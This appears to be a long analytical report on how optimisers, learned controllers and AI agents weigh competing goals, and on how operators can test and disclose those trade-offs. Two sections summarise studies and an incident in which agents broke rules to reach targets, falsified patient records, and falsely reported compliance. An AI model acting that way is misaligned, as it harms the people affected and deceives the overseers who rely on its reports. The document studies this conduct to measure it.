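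The weights on discomfort help explain the result. Every 12 hours, the MPC software tried different weights and chose the lowest that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10 percent. It then raised that weight slightly for the day and cut it sharply for the night.

The researchers could not do this with the learned controller, an unusual type that keeps adjusting its own small formula after installation. Its reward priced discomfort at 3 dollars per degree-hour, enough to pay for 20 kWh at the local rate. But that price affected the heating only through nightly adjustments to the formula. The formula's weight on temperature started near zero, jumped on the first day and was still rising when the trial ended. The stated price never changed, so the rise was drift, in this case towards comfort.

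The trial covered one house, with 23 usable days per method in two different winters, so it can't show that learned controllers generally sacrifice comfort. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports the opposite result in a real building, where a learned controller improved temperature control by 68 percent over the best rule-based one during a two-month cooling season and used no more energy.

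Designers can also keep comfort out of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in two commercial buildings where the reward counted only the energy used for cooling, while comfort and safety were set as limits. The software handed control back to the old system when it had no safe action. Limits like these can stay outside the network, where an operator can read and change them.

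### Letting the software adjust the weight

Some training methods replace the fixed weight with a limit and find the weight automatically. The designer chooses the most discomfort to allow, d. During training, the software repeatedly estimates the discomfort, V, that the controller will cause, and updates the weight λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (V − d), but never below 0 or above a cap, λmax.

The number η sets how fast the weight changes. If the limit is 5 degree-hours, the estimate is 8 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.3. The controller then learns to heat more. Once discomfort drops below the limit, the weight falls, and ideally it settles where the controller just meets the limit. The designer never has to decide what a degree-hour is worth, although the final weight implies a value.

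In the simulated house, Liebeskind and colleagues set the limit on discomfort to zero. Discomfort can't be negative, so the rule could only raise the weight. Discomfort also couldn't reach zero, because some training periods began with the house already outside the comfort range and the house had no cooling. In all ten training runs, the weight rose to its cap of 100.

The table gives averages for two-week test periods. The learned controllers in it all use the same basic training method.

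| Controller | Energy (kWh per square metre) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, weight 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Learned, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Learned, automatic weight (ended at 100) | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| Learned, fixed weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

Here the cap, which looks like a technical safeguard, set the weight. A weight of 100 means using up to 400 kWh to avoid one degree-hour, which nobody would choose knowingly. Compared with a weight of 2, the automatic version used a third more energy and avoided fewer than six degree-hours in two weeks, at about 24 kWh each. It also left twice as much discomfort as a fixed weight of 100. An operator who knew only that the comfort limit was zero would have no reason to suspect any of this.

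A limit above zero would let the weight settle, but it would apply to a total, so ten hours at one degree too cold would count the same as two hours at five degrees too cold. The method also controls only the average over the conditions used in training, so a harsh week can exceed the limit. The weight stops adjusting when training ends, so if the family later starts working from home and the total exceeds the limit, nothing in the installed network will bring the total back under it.

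These results come from one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, but the cause of the failure isn't specific to that house. Any limit the controller can't meet will push the weight to its cap.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Most designers of learned controllers seem to choose weights the way the depot's planner did, by trying values until the results look right. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of heating and cooling that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. They add that studies usually report a single value for the weight. That value means little to a reader who doesn't know whether it falls in the range where the weight has much effect.

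Serena Booth and colleagues studied this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In computer experiments, they confirmed that a designer can overfit a reward to one training method, so that it works well with that method but badly with another method or other settings. They found the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards. An organisation that upgrades its training software but keeps its old reward may therefore change the trade-off between objectives without meaning to.

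The experts also tended to score each situation by how good or bad it looked on its own, although training maximises the total over time. Suppose a heating controller earns 1 point for a comfortable hour and loses 10 for an hour cold enough to freeze the pipes. Both scores look sensible, but a plan with one freezing hour and 11 extra comfortable hours gets a higher total than a plan with neither. An indifference test, in which a person compares whole sequences of events, can reveal such a mistake before training.

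### When a language model writes the formula

Language models can turn a manager's written description of a problem into a formula and a program that solves it. This may make optimisers easier to inspect and change, since a manager could ask for a fairness rule in ordinary words. But the translation from description to formula is also a new step at which a secondary objective can be lost.

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a program that runs and returns a workable plan for the wrong problem. Its examples include a stock plan that ignores expiry dates and a delivery plan that leaves out time windows, so trucks arrive after the customers have left. In both cases the solver reports that its plan is the best.

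Lian and colleagues wrote 190 deliberately hard retail problems, each with up to about 30 interacting rules. In the most extreme result, 91.1 percent of the programs returned a workable plan but only 0.5 percent were correct. More recent models do much better on other tests. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) examined 4,602 programs that reported an optimal result and found that 338 of them, or 7.3 percent, gave the wrong value. The share was 1.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 7.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

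A formula can give the correct value and still be incomplete. If a depot's cheapest plan already meets an emissions limit, a program that omits the limit returns the same plan at the same cost. The omission changes the result only when the cheapest plan exceeds the limit.

Missing constraints are a common error. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37.3 percent of errors to them on one standard set of problems, and 20.0 percent on a harder set. Reading the mathematics before approving the program may not help, because the two can differ. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 18,204 answers from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models. Each answer was supposed to contain a written formula and a program. They could confirm that the two matched in only 43.2 percent of answers, partly because many of the programs didn't run.

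They compared 951 pairs rule by rule. In 415 of these, the written formula had a rule that the program lacked, so a manager who approved the formula would have approved a rule that never took effect. In 546, the program had a rule that the formula lacked. Larger models produced matching pairs more often. The largest did so in 67.7 percent of its answers, and current models would probably do better. Even a matching pair can be wrong, because a model can leave the same requirement out of both the formula and the program.

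Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, propose checks that don't require a known correct answer. For example, a program must be wrong if a larger budget makes its plan worse, or if its plan costs money when demand is zero. The checks caught 56.1 percent of the main types of error and flagged no correct programs. They can't detect a missing rule that wouldn't have affected any of the test cases, such as the depot's emissions limit.

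*TACIT* (2026) notes that faults in a deployed formula show up in its decisions. Dispatchers will soon notice trucks that arrive too late, but they are much less likely to notice a missing emissions term, because the plan will look normal and cost less.

A language model can also produce the plan directly, without a solver. *ConstraintBench* (2026) gave six leading models 200 planning tasks. The best model satisfied all the constraints in 65.0 percent of the tasks. Crew scheduling was the hardest, with an average success rate of 0.8 percent. Plans that satisfied the constraints came within 4 to 11 percent of the best possible score on average, so the models had more trouble with the constraints than with the main goal.

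### Agents with a performance target

A language-model agent doesn't only write a plan but also carries out a task in many steps, reading files and running programs. Its instructions often combine a target with rules about safety, honesty or the law, without numerical weights for balancing them.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a test of what agents do when a performance target conflicts with a constraint. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent works towards a target in a simulated computer system. Nineteen scenarios concern healthcare, and five concern logistics, supply chains and industry. In one healthcare scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model falsified the records of 25 other patients.

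Every scenario comes in two versions. The mandated version demands the result, while the incentivised version only makes it attractive. In a supply-chain scenario, for instance, the agent must either ensure that a purchase order passes a budget audit or hears that a pass would be "great but not mandatory". The researchers tested 12 models and counted the runs in which an agent intentionally broke a rule to reach its target. These are some of the results:

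| Model | All runs | Incentivised | Mandated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Overall, agents broke rules only a little more often in the versions that mandated the result than in those that incentivised it. The rates were 34 percent and 29 percent across the pairs with two valid runs, so an operator can't rely on softer wording to protect a secondary objective.

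Other details of the setting had a much larger effect. In two scenarios that involved almost the same statistical check, the violation rate was 66.7 percent when the agent was preparing a journal article and 4.5 percent when it was preparing a grant application. This makes it hard to predict from tests in a hospital how an agent will behave in a depot.

Newer models weren't reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors, and the rate fell for five and rose for four. Only two changes were too large to be plausible sampling error, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0 percent in version 4.1 to 62.8 percent in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3 percent in version 5.1 to 21.2 percent in version 5.5.

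These percentages don't estimate how often agents break rules at work, because the scenarios are artificial and each one puts a target in conflict with a rule, which most everyday tasks don't. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few scenarios. GPT-5.5's rate could plausibly be between 10 and 34 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7's zero is consistent with failures in up to about 9 percent of similar scenarios.

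Four language models judged the runs, and no person checked their scores. In 96.5 percent of runs, at least three of the four agreed on whether a violation had occurred, but they could all make the same mistakes. Three of them judged their own runs more leniently than the other judges did, so the researchers left those self-assessments out.

### Rules in a document and rules in the request

A company's rules on safety, privacy or fair treatment are more likely to be in an internal procedure than in each request to an agent. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They created seven fictional organisations with staff lists, documents and work tools, and 97 scenarios in which the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. The correct response was to stop and report the problem.

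The researchers put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document. They also ran each task with and without persistence, meaning instructions to see the work through and automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. The average violation rates for 12 open models were as follows:

| Place of the rule | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
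| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

With persistence and the rule in a document, the rate ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. All 12 models broke rules more often when the rules were in a document than when the same rules were in the request.

Agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason.

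An instruction to keep going until the job is done therefore works somewhat like a larger weight on the main goal. Operators have good reason to include it, since an agent that gives up easily isn't much use. But they don't set this weight as a number, and the instruction's effect varies from model to model. About half of the extra violations happened before any reminder arrived, so leaving out the reminders would prevent only some of them.

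Final reports were a poor way to discover violations. In a sample of 178 runs with violations, the agent falsely claimed in 60 reports that it had followed the rule. In another 49, it described the action without calling it a violation, and in two it didn't mention the action. It admitted the violation in only 67 reports, and in most of those it gave a justification.

Unfinished-Bench is stronger evidence than ODCV-Bench in one respect, because a program identified violations from changes in the simulated system, and language models judged only the agents' reasons and reports. However, Unfinished-Bench covers no proprietary models and runs its agents in a single software framework. The agents also couldn't ask a colleague for approval, as they might in a real company.

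### Following a formula and breaking a rule

A classical optimiser breaks a soft constraint when that improves its score, as PJM's software does with the limits on power lines. An engineer with the formula and the day's data can work out why. Raising the penalty far enough changes the result if a workable alternative exists.

An agent can state a rule correctly and then break it. Its instructions contain no penalty that explains the choice, and it may follow the same rule in one document or role and break it in another. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own runs afterwards, Grok 4.20 classified 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and seven of the 11 models that had violations did so for at least 82 percent of theirs. Explaining the rule more clearly is therefore unlikely to be enough. A learned controller can't state a rule and has no formula to inspect, but an engineer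 can test it in thousands of situations and record what it does.

An organisation can combine the systems by letting a language model write the formula and a solver choose the plan. A hard constraint in the formula then applies to every plan, however strongly the request emphasises cost. This protection works only if the language model includes the constraint and can't remove it later, so a person or a separate program has to check the formula.

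There is little evidence from real use, even for learned controllers. Before their own trial, Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes. The figures for model-written formulas and for agents with targets come from tests rather than real use. These tests can show that a failure is possible and which conditions make it more common, but not how often it happens in deployment.

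At least one serious incident has happened outside a simulated environment. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on an incident that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve, and increasingly turned to methods that were out of bounds. They were taking a cybersecurity test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent that plans deliveries or staff rotas would break a rule. To find that out, companies would have to compare their agents' actions with the rules that applied, because the agents' own reports may omit violations.

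## How to measure the trade-off a system is making

An optimiser's settings file can be misleading about the trade-off the system actually makes. For example, a CO2 weight of 80 euros per tonne may have no effect on the plan, or a small price change may cancel its effect. Finding the real trade-off requires testing, and the available tests depend on whether the tester can run the software or only see its decisions.

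### Rerunning past days

To rerun past days, an operator needs the saved inputs, such as orders, vehicles and prices. The operator first reruns each day with the current settings and checks that the software returns the plan the depot used. If it doesn't, the inputs or the software may have changed, or the search may have stopped at a different plan within the solver tolerance. The operator then changes the weight, reruns each day, and plots the cost and CO2 of every plan. The curve of Pareto-efficient plans on this graph is called the frontier.

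The choice of weights affects which plans appear. Energy Exemplar suggests using two weights that add up to one and moving from all the weight on one goal to all on the other. At the depot, with cost in euros and CO2 in tonnes, eleven evenly spaced pairs would produce Plan A ten times and Plan C once. Plan B would never appear, because it scores best only when CO2 has between 98.7 and 99.7 percent of the weight.

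The operator can search more efficiently by using the plans already found to choose the next weight. Plan A costs 200 euros less than Plan C and emits 1.2 tonnes more, so they tie at a weight of 167 euros per tonne. At that weight the software finds Plan B, which beats both. A and B tie at 75 euros per tonne, and B and C tie at 350. Runs at those two weights find no better plan, so B wins at any weight from 75 to 350. Establishing this takes five runs, including one at each extreme. To find Plan D, the operator has to vary a limit on emissions instead of a weight.

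The range also shows how easily a change in the weight would alter the plan. With a weight of 80 euros, a change of 5 euros would switch the depot to Plan A, while switching it to Plan C would take a change of 270. An operator who repeats the test for a year can count the days on which a 10 percent change in the weight would alter the plan. If there are very few such days, the exact weight matters little for now.

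Rerunning the optimiser on a large problem is slow, since each rerun can take as long as the original search. Graphs also become hard to read with more than three goals. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to explore larger sets of plans, including searching them for patterns, and notes that these methods are scattered across many fields. Rerunning also means assuming that a different plan would have left the next day's inputs unchanged, which is doubtful if late deliveries drive customers away.

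### What a limit costs

A shadow price is the cost of tightening a limit by one unit. If the optimiser solves a linear program, it calculates the shadow prices along with the plan. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey, give the rule that connects the two. For every limit,

(distance between the plan and the limit) × (shadow price) = 0.

A limit that the plan doesn't reach therefore has a shadow price of zero. If the depot allows 6 tonnes of CO2 a day, the limit has no effect, because even Plan A emits only 5.

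The depot chooses among whole plans, so it has no exact shadow prices, but the operator can tighten the limit and rerun the software:

| Limit on CO2 (tonnes) | Change of plan | Extra cost (euros) | Cost per tonne (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 4.2 | A to B | 60 | 75 |
| 4.2 to 4.1 | B to D | 90 | 900 |
| 4.1 to 3.8 | D to C | 50 | 167 |

A manager who saw only the 900 euros might conclude that further cuts were unaffordable, even though the next 0.3 tonnes cost much less. Shadow prices apply only to small changes from the current limit.

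The shadow price of a soft limit in a linear program can't exceed the penalty for breaking that limit. If the shadow price often equals the penalty, that is a sign that the software regularly breaks the limit.

### Removing a goal

The simplest test for silent deprioritisation is to set a goal's weight to zero and see whether any decision changes. Without the CO2 term, the depot's software switches from Plan B to Plan A, which emits 0.8 tonnes more. The software still picks Plan B without the fairness term for shift lengths, which had a weight of 1.

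A plan may stay unchanged because the weight is too low or because the cheapest plan is already the fairest. To find out which, the operator can multiply the weight by a thousand. If the plan then changes, a fairer one was available and the original weight was too small to select it. If it stays the same, there may be no fairer plan, or an earlier program may have removed it. At a depot that books vans in the evening and plans routes in the morning, the operator would have to rerun both programs to check.

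Two terms can also favour the same plans. If the depot's fuel price includes a carbon tax, removing the separate CO2 term may change little because the tax still favours the cleaner plan. The operator should remove each term alone and then both together. Some plans will differ by chance when the solver stops early, so the operator also needs a second run at the original settings to estimate how many of the changes are due to chance.

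### Working backwards from decisions

A city that hires a delivery company may see the company's routes but not its software. Inverse optimisation estimates the weights from such decisions. The method assumes that the software minimises a score f(x, θ) over the available plans x, where θ stands for the unknown weights. If the software chose plan x*, the weights that fit are all those for which

f(x*, θ) ≤ f(x, θ) for every available plan x.

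Suppose the city sees that the depot chose Plan B and knows the other three plans. With w as the weight on CO2, B must score at least as well as each of them:

- Against A: 10,060 + 4.2w ≤ 10,000 + 5.0w, so w ≥ 75.
- Against C: 10,060 + 4.2w ≤ 10,200 + 3.8w, so w ≤ 350.
- Against D: 10,060 + 4.2w ≤ 10,150 + 4.1w, so w ≤ 900.

This choice shows only that the weight lies between 75 and 350. Chan and colleagues explain that analysts commonly pick the value closest to a prior guess from those that fit the observed choice. An analyst who guessed 50 would report 75, while one who guessed 200 would report 200, an estimate that looks precise but only repeats the guess.

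Seeing the depot choose among different options narrows the range of possible weights. If, on another day, it declines to spend 60 euros to save half a tonne, the weight can't be above 120 euros per tonne. A hundred more days with the original four plans wouldn't narrow the range further. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2018) reports that its method can learn linear formulas from relatively few past decisions, but the learner must have the same information as the decision-maker. An outsider often doesn't know which plans the company rejected.

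If the depot chose Plan D, no weight would fit. The analyst could report the closest weight, 350, which leaves D's score 55 euros worse than the best one. But a depot with a hard limit of 4.1 tonnes would also choose D, and it has no CO2 weight. The 55-euro error therefore suggests that the analyst may have assumed the wrong kind of formula.

Combining decisions from different people causes a similar problem. If one dispatcher always picks A and another always picks C, their average is 10,100 euros and 4.4 tonnes, which is worse than B on both goals. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) gives an example in which only weights of zero make such an average optimal. Zero weights make every possible choice optimal, so they give no information about the trade-off. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) describes a method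 that always returns some nonzero weights, even for an inefficient plan, but it can't separate the two dispatchers.

Preferences can also change over time. *Balancing Operators Risk Averseness in Model Predictive Control* (2024) examined flood control at the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea and found that the operators' priorities shifted. A single weight fitted to all their decisions might not describe their priorities on any one day.

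### Amazon's drivers and a university battery

*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to delivery routes that Amazon released for a contest. Experienced drivers often depart from the shortest route because they know about parking and slow streets. The researchers used 6,112 of their routes in five US metropolitan areas to estimate how reluctant the drivers were to go from one part of a city to another. They then used these estimates to predict 3,072 other routes.

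The contest's score is zero when the predicted route matches the actual one, and rises with differences in the order of stops and the travel times between them. A general form of inverse optimisation scored 0.0535. A version designed for routes scored 0.0302, which would have placed second among the 48 finalists. Part of that improvement came from human insight, because the researchers had added penalties to this version for patterns they spotted in the data, such as the drivers' habit of finishing one area before starting another.

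The result is good evidence that inverse optimisation can predict decisions, but weaker evidence that it finds the true weights. The researchers couldn't measure the error in their estimated weights because nobody knows the drivers' real ones. When they randomly changed the estimates by about 1 percent, the score became only 4 percent worse, so somewhat different weights can evidently produce almost equally good predictions.

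Researchers have also tried to infer how owners run batteries. In *Predicting Strategic Energy Storage Behaviors* (2023), Bian, Zheng and colleagues estimate a battery's software settings from past prices and the battery's behaviour, and prove that their estimates approach the true values for one class of battery models. *Perturbed Decision-Focused Learning for Modeling Strategic Energy Storage* (2024) tested a related method on a university battery in Queensland, using six months of data for training and three for testing. The method beat two alternatives, although several days of data were missing and the battery's behaviour was partly random.

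An auditor may not need an exact estimate. If a company says it values CO2 at 80 euros per tonne but its decisions are consistent only with a weight below 75 euros, either the statement or the assumed formula is wrong.

### Indifference tests for learned systems

Designers of a learned controller can examine the reward they trained it with. An indifference test asks what chance of a bad outcome would make a gamble exactly as good as a safe alternative. Let G be the total reward for a sequence of events and p the chance that the gamble succeeds. The tester solves

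G(safe alternative) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure).

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the car crashes on one trip in six, so the reward favours driving at any lower crash rate. If trips are ten kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, this break-even rate is one crash every 55 kilometres.

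*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to published research. It reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving and examined ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information to calculate the rewards. In seven of those nine, a car that crashed halfway to its destination received a higher total reward than one that stayed parked.

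The other two did not require safe driving either. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing video game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard. All were research projects, so the results don't show how commercial driverless cars balance safety and progress.

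Knox and colleagues accept that a severe penalty for crashes can teach a beginner never to move, so they suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves. They also found proxies for good driving in at least 13 of the 19 papers. Some rewards penalised changing lanes, for example, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

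An indifference test needs only arithmetic, but it applies to the reward, not the trained network. The network may behave differently because training is imperfect. The test also covers only the outcomes the tester thinks of.

### Later work on rewards

Three years after Knox and colleagues' paper, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for checking driving rewards. It called for an automatic one because checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical for a task as complex as driving. In simulations in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward that included a measure of risk led to fewer collisions than two other rewards, which had collision rates of 42.5 and 35.5 percent at one traffic density.

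The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues also introduced a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of results, and the designer checks which result in each pair earns more reward. If there are no ties,

score = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements).

A reward that agrees on eight pairs out of ten scores 0.6. In a test with 11 specialists, having this score raised their success in picking a good reward by 41 percent.

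In a harder task from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 specialists adjusted eight weights for a simulated moon landing. The six who saw the score produced controllers that reached the landing pad in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for the five who didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few people its true size is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

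The score counts every disagreement equally. A reward that ranks 99 out of 100 pairs as a person would scores 0.98, even if the pair it gets wrong compares a crash with a parked car. An indifference test would reveal that mistake.

An operator usually can't read the reward behind a language-model agent, but can run the same task with one instruction removed and compare how often the agent breaks a rule. The previous section's tests with and without persistence worked this way.

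### Comparing outcomes

All these methods can miss a gap between the formula and the real world. To find one, the operator needs measurements from outside the software and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, as in Itron's evaluation of California's batteries.

A depot could choose at random which weeks to run with the CO2 term and which without it, then compare fuel purchases. Random choice makes it unlikely that all the busy weeks fall in one group. Comparing this year with last year would also include the effects of changes in weather, customers and vehicles. Switching week by week works poorly if the effects of one week carry over into the next, as they might when a tiring rota makes people ill.

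The measurements can reveal a faulty proxy. Suppose the software estimates CO2 from distance and predicts that Plan B saves 0.8 tonnes compared with Plan A, but fuel receipts show a saving of only 0.3 tonnes because B's routes go through heavy traffic. The depot is then paying 200 euros per tonne saved instead of 75. Checking the software's CO2 figure against another distance-based estimate would repeat the error.

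Fairness needs a measure of how a burden is spread, which can be hard to get without collecting private data. In the system that Nikolić and colleagues designed, households pass on running totals of their discomfort and its square. The variance then follows from

variance = average of the squares − square of the average.

Three households with discomforts of 1, 1 and 7 have the same average discomfort as three households with 3 each, but the variance is 8 in the first group and 0 in the second.

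An improvement in a measured result can be real and still mislead. In the lending model by Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender that counts only its prediction errors can appear to do better after deployment, because those errors fall as applicants become less able to repay. The lender would have to track the borrowers' own situation to notice this decline.

### Whether people choose better when they see the alternatives

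A measured trade-off is useful only if someone can judge it. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested whether 99 people could judge the trade-offs made by a simulated delivery robot, which had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Participants received a price for each, such as one dollar per second, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Half the time, the robot had used weights that didn't match the prices.

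Everyone saw the route and its results. About half the participants also saw one to three efficient alternatives, with a statement of what each would gain and lose. This raised the odds of a correct answer 3.8 times. The study's statistical model implies these rates for a typical participant and question:

| | Robot used the participant's prices | Robot used other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 68% correct | 44% correct |
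| Route and alternatives | 89% correct | 75% correct |

When people saw no alternatives, they missed the wrong weights more often than they noticed them, and they were about as confident in their answers as when the weights were right. A manager who looks only at the chosen plan may therefore feel sure of a trade-off that is wrong. Real managers seldom have a price list for their goals, so they might do worse than the participants, although they know their own business better.

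The form of the explanation may matter less. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. Participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of 19 goals that could not all be achieved together. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received standard answers about which goals conflicted. The other group could question a language model in their own words.

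The language-model group averaged 20.8 points out of 27, and the other group averaged 20.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but the language-model group rated its explanations as more helpful. People in that group who asked more questions tended to score higher, but they may have been more motivated. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped.

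### Choosing a method

Removing a goal is a good first test for an operator who can run the software, because it needs only one extra run per day. An outsider has to rely on past decisions or measured outcomes. Only a comparison of outcomes can reveal a goal that nobody put in the formula, and only if someone measures that goal.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Problems it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
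| Frontier sweep | Software and past inputs | Many runs per day studied | A weight that passes over attractive plans |
| Weight range | Software and past inputs | A few runs per day studied | A plan close to switching through drift |
| Shadow price | Solver output, or software and past inputs | Very low for linear programs, otherwise one or more extra runs | A limit that has no effect or costs too much |
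| Goal removal | Software and past inputs | One extra run per day studied | Silent deprioritisation |
| Inverse optimisation | Past decisions and the options available | Specialist analysis | Drift, or a stated weight that doesn't match the decisions |
| Indifference test | Reward formula | Simple arithmetic | A reward that tolerates too much risk |
| Outcome comparison | Independent measurements and a baseline | Often months of data | Proxy exploitation and missing goals |

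## What can be disclosed, logged and reviewed

A test can show that a depot will pay up to 80 euros to avoid a tonne of CO2, but a reviewer needs records to find out whether anyone chose that figure deliberately and when somebody last considered it. Grid operators in the United States and Australia already have to publish their penalties, and newer European rules give some workers a right to learn how software makes decisions about them.

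### Line penalties in American rulebooks

FERC's *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018), better known as Order No. 844, requires the organisations that run regional power markets to disclose their power-line penalties in their tariffs, the public rulebooks that FERC approves. Each tariff must include the penalty values used in the software, the circumstances in which a penalty can set the price of electricity, and any procedure for changing a value temporarily. The procedure must include telling market participants about any change "as soon as practicable".

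FERC's reasons were commercial. Penalties can affect prices a good deal, and a company that doesn't know them can't protect itself against price swings or challenge the operator's practice. Nobody who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Potomac Economics wanted FERC to go further and make penalties reflect how dangerous each overload is. FERC declined because the order was only about making existing practice visible, so an operator with a badly chosen penalty could comply by publishing it.

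Compliance changed little for two operators. FERC's *Order on Compliance* (2019) found that MISO's tariff already met most of the requirements and required MISO only to add how soon it would announce temporary changes. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a market in the central United States, already had its penalties in its tariff. It added a yearly review, which FERC (2019) described as an existing practice. FERC also asked SPP to clarify whether it ever changed penalties temporarily, since a yearly review wouldn't cover a change that lasted only an afternoon.

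The trading firm XO Energy had complained that PJM changed penalties without giving notice or a reason, so traders could only infer a change from corrected prices the next day. PJM's new tariff allows it to raise a penalty above the default if more expensive generators could still relieve the line. It can lower one if cheaper generators are enough and a costly one that barely helps would otherwise set the price. PJM said it intended to post changes by the next business day but would not commit to a deadline. Its market monitor asked for a deadline, but FERC replied that Order No. 844 didn't require one.

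In the same filing, PJM gave up its routine practice of raising the limits of overloaded lines in its software. Order No. 844 had not required this, so it is the best, though still weak, evidence in these three cases that disclosure changed how a market runs. The monitor had already recommended that PJM state its policy on penalties and prices, and PJM justified the change by citing the need for accurate price signals. Having to describe the old practice in public may have hastened its end, but the filing doesn't show that.

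The rules also created a record when FERC suspended the penalty on Virginia's Northern Neck in 2022. The reason for the suspension was published, and FERC required PJM to keep reporting on congestion there until the line upgrade was finished. PJM's *Fifteenth and Final Informational Filing on Status of Transmission Constraint* (2025) ended the series four days after workers completed the last part of the project.

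### SPP's yearly review

SPP's tariff requires a report on its penalties by 1 August each year, and its board must approve any changes by 1 November. *2025 Annual Violation Relaxation Limit Analysis* (Harris, 2025) describes how SPP reran its real-time software for 40 days of 2024 with the current penalty and five alternatives. In all five alternatives, the penalty rises as the overload gets worse.

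| Penalty (dollars per megawatt) | Average marginal energy cost (dollars per MWh) | Breaches of line limits | Five-minute intervals short of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (current) | 46.17 | 14,298 | 617 |
| 750 to 1,500 | 42.48 | 20,095 | 638 |
| 750 to 3,000 | 50.77 | 20,450 | 661 |
| 750 to 4,000 | 64.23 | 20,596 | 711 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 70.61 | 13,004 | 813 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 114.99 | 15,638 | 1,414 |

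Three of the alternatives, including the one with the highest penalties, did worse than the current penalty on all three measures. Of the other two, the one with the lowest penalties cut the cost of energy by 8 percent but led to 41 percent more breaches. The one with penalties of 3,000 to 4,000 dollars led to 9 percent fewer breaches but raised the cost of energy by 53 percent.

SPP recommended no change because no alternative reduced both costs and breaches. By that test, SPP would keep any Pareto-efficient setting it already used. If it had been using penalties of 3,000 to 4,000 dollars, it would have kept them, because no other schedule in the table has fewer breaches. If it had been using the lowest penalties, it would have kept those too, because no other schedule costs less. Rerunning past days shows what each choice costs, but someone still has to decide how much to pay to avoid a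 breach, and the recommendation doesn't specify an amount.

SPP's reviews have led to changes, however. The flat penalty of 1,500 dollars came out of the 2022 review and took effect in June 2023. SPP counted 71,648 breaches in the real-time market in the year to June 2023 and 40,282 in the following year, a fall of 44 percent. Fuel also became cheaper, so the new penalty may explain only part of the fall.

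### Australia's schedule and its log of urgent changes

AEMO's public schedule of penalties covers 50 types of limit. For most, it gives the current penalty factor, the previous one and an explanation of the ranking. For example, a limit that protects a line from overheating has a factor of 30, while one that keeps the voltage stable has 35. AEMO explains that heat limits usually allow for a period well above five minutes, the length of a dispatch interval, so the software should break them first. With this explanation, an engineer can check years later whether the reason still holds, which would be impossible from the number 30 alone.

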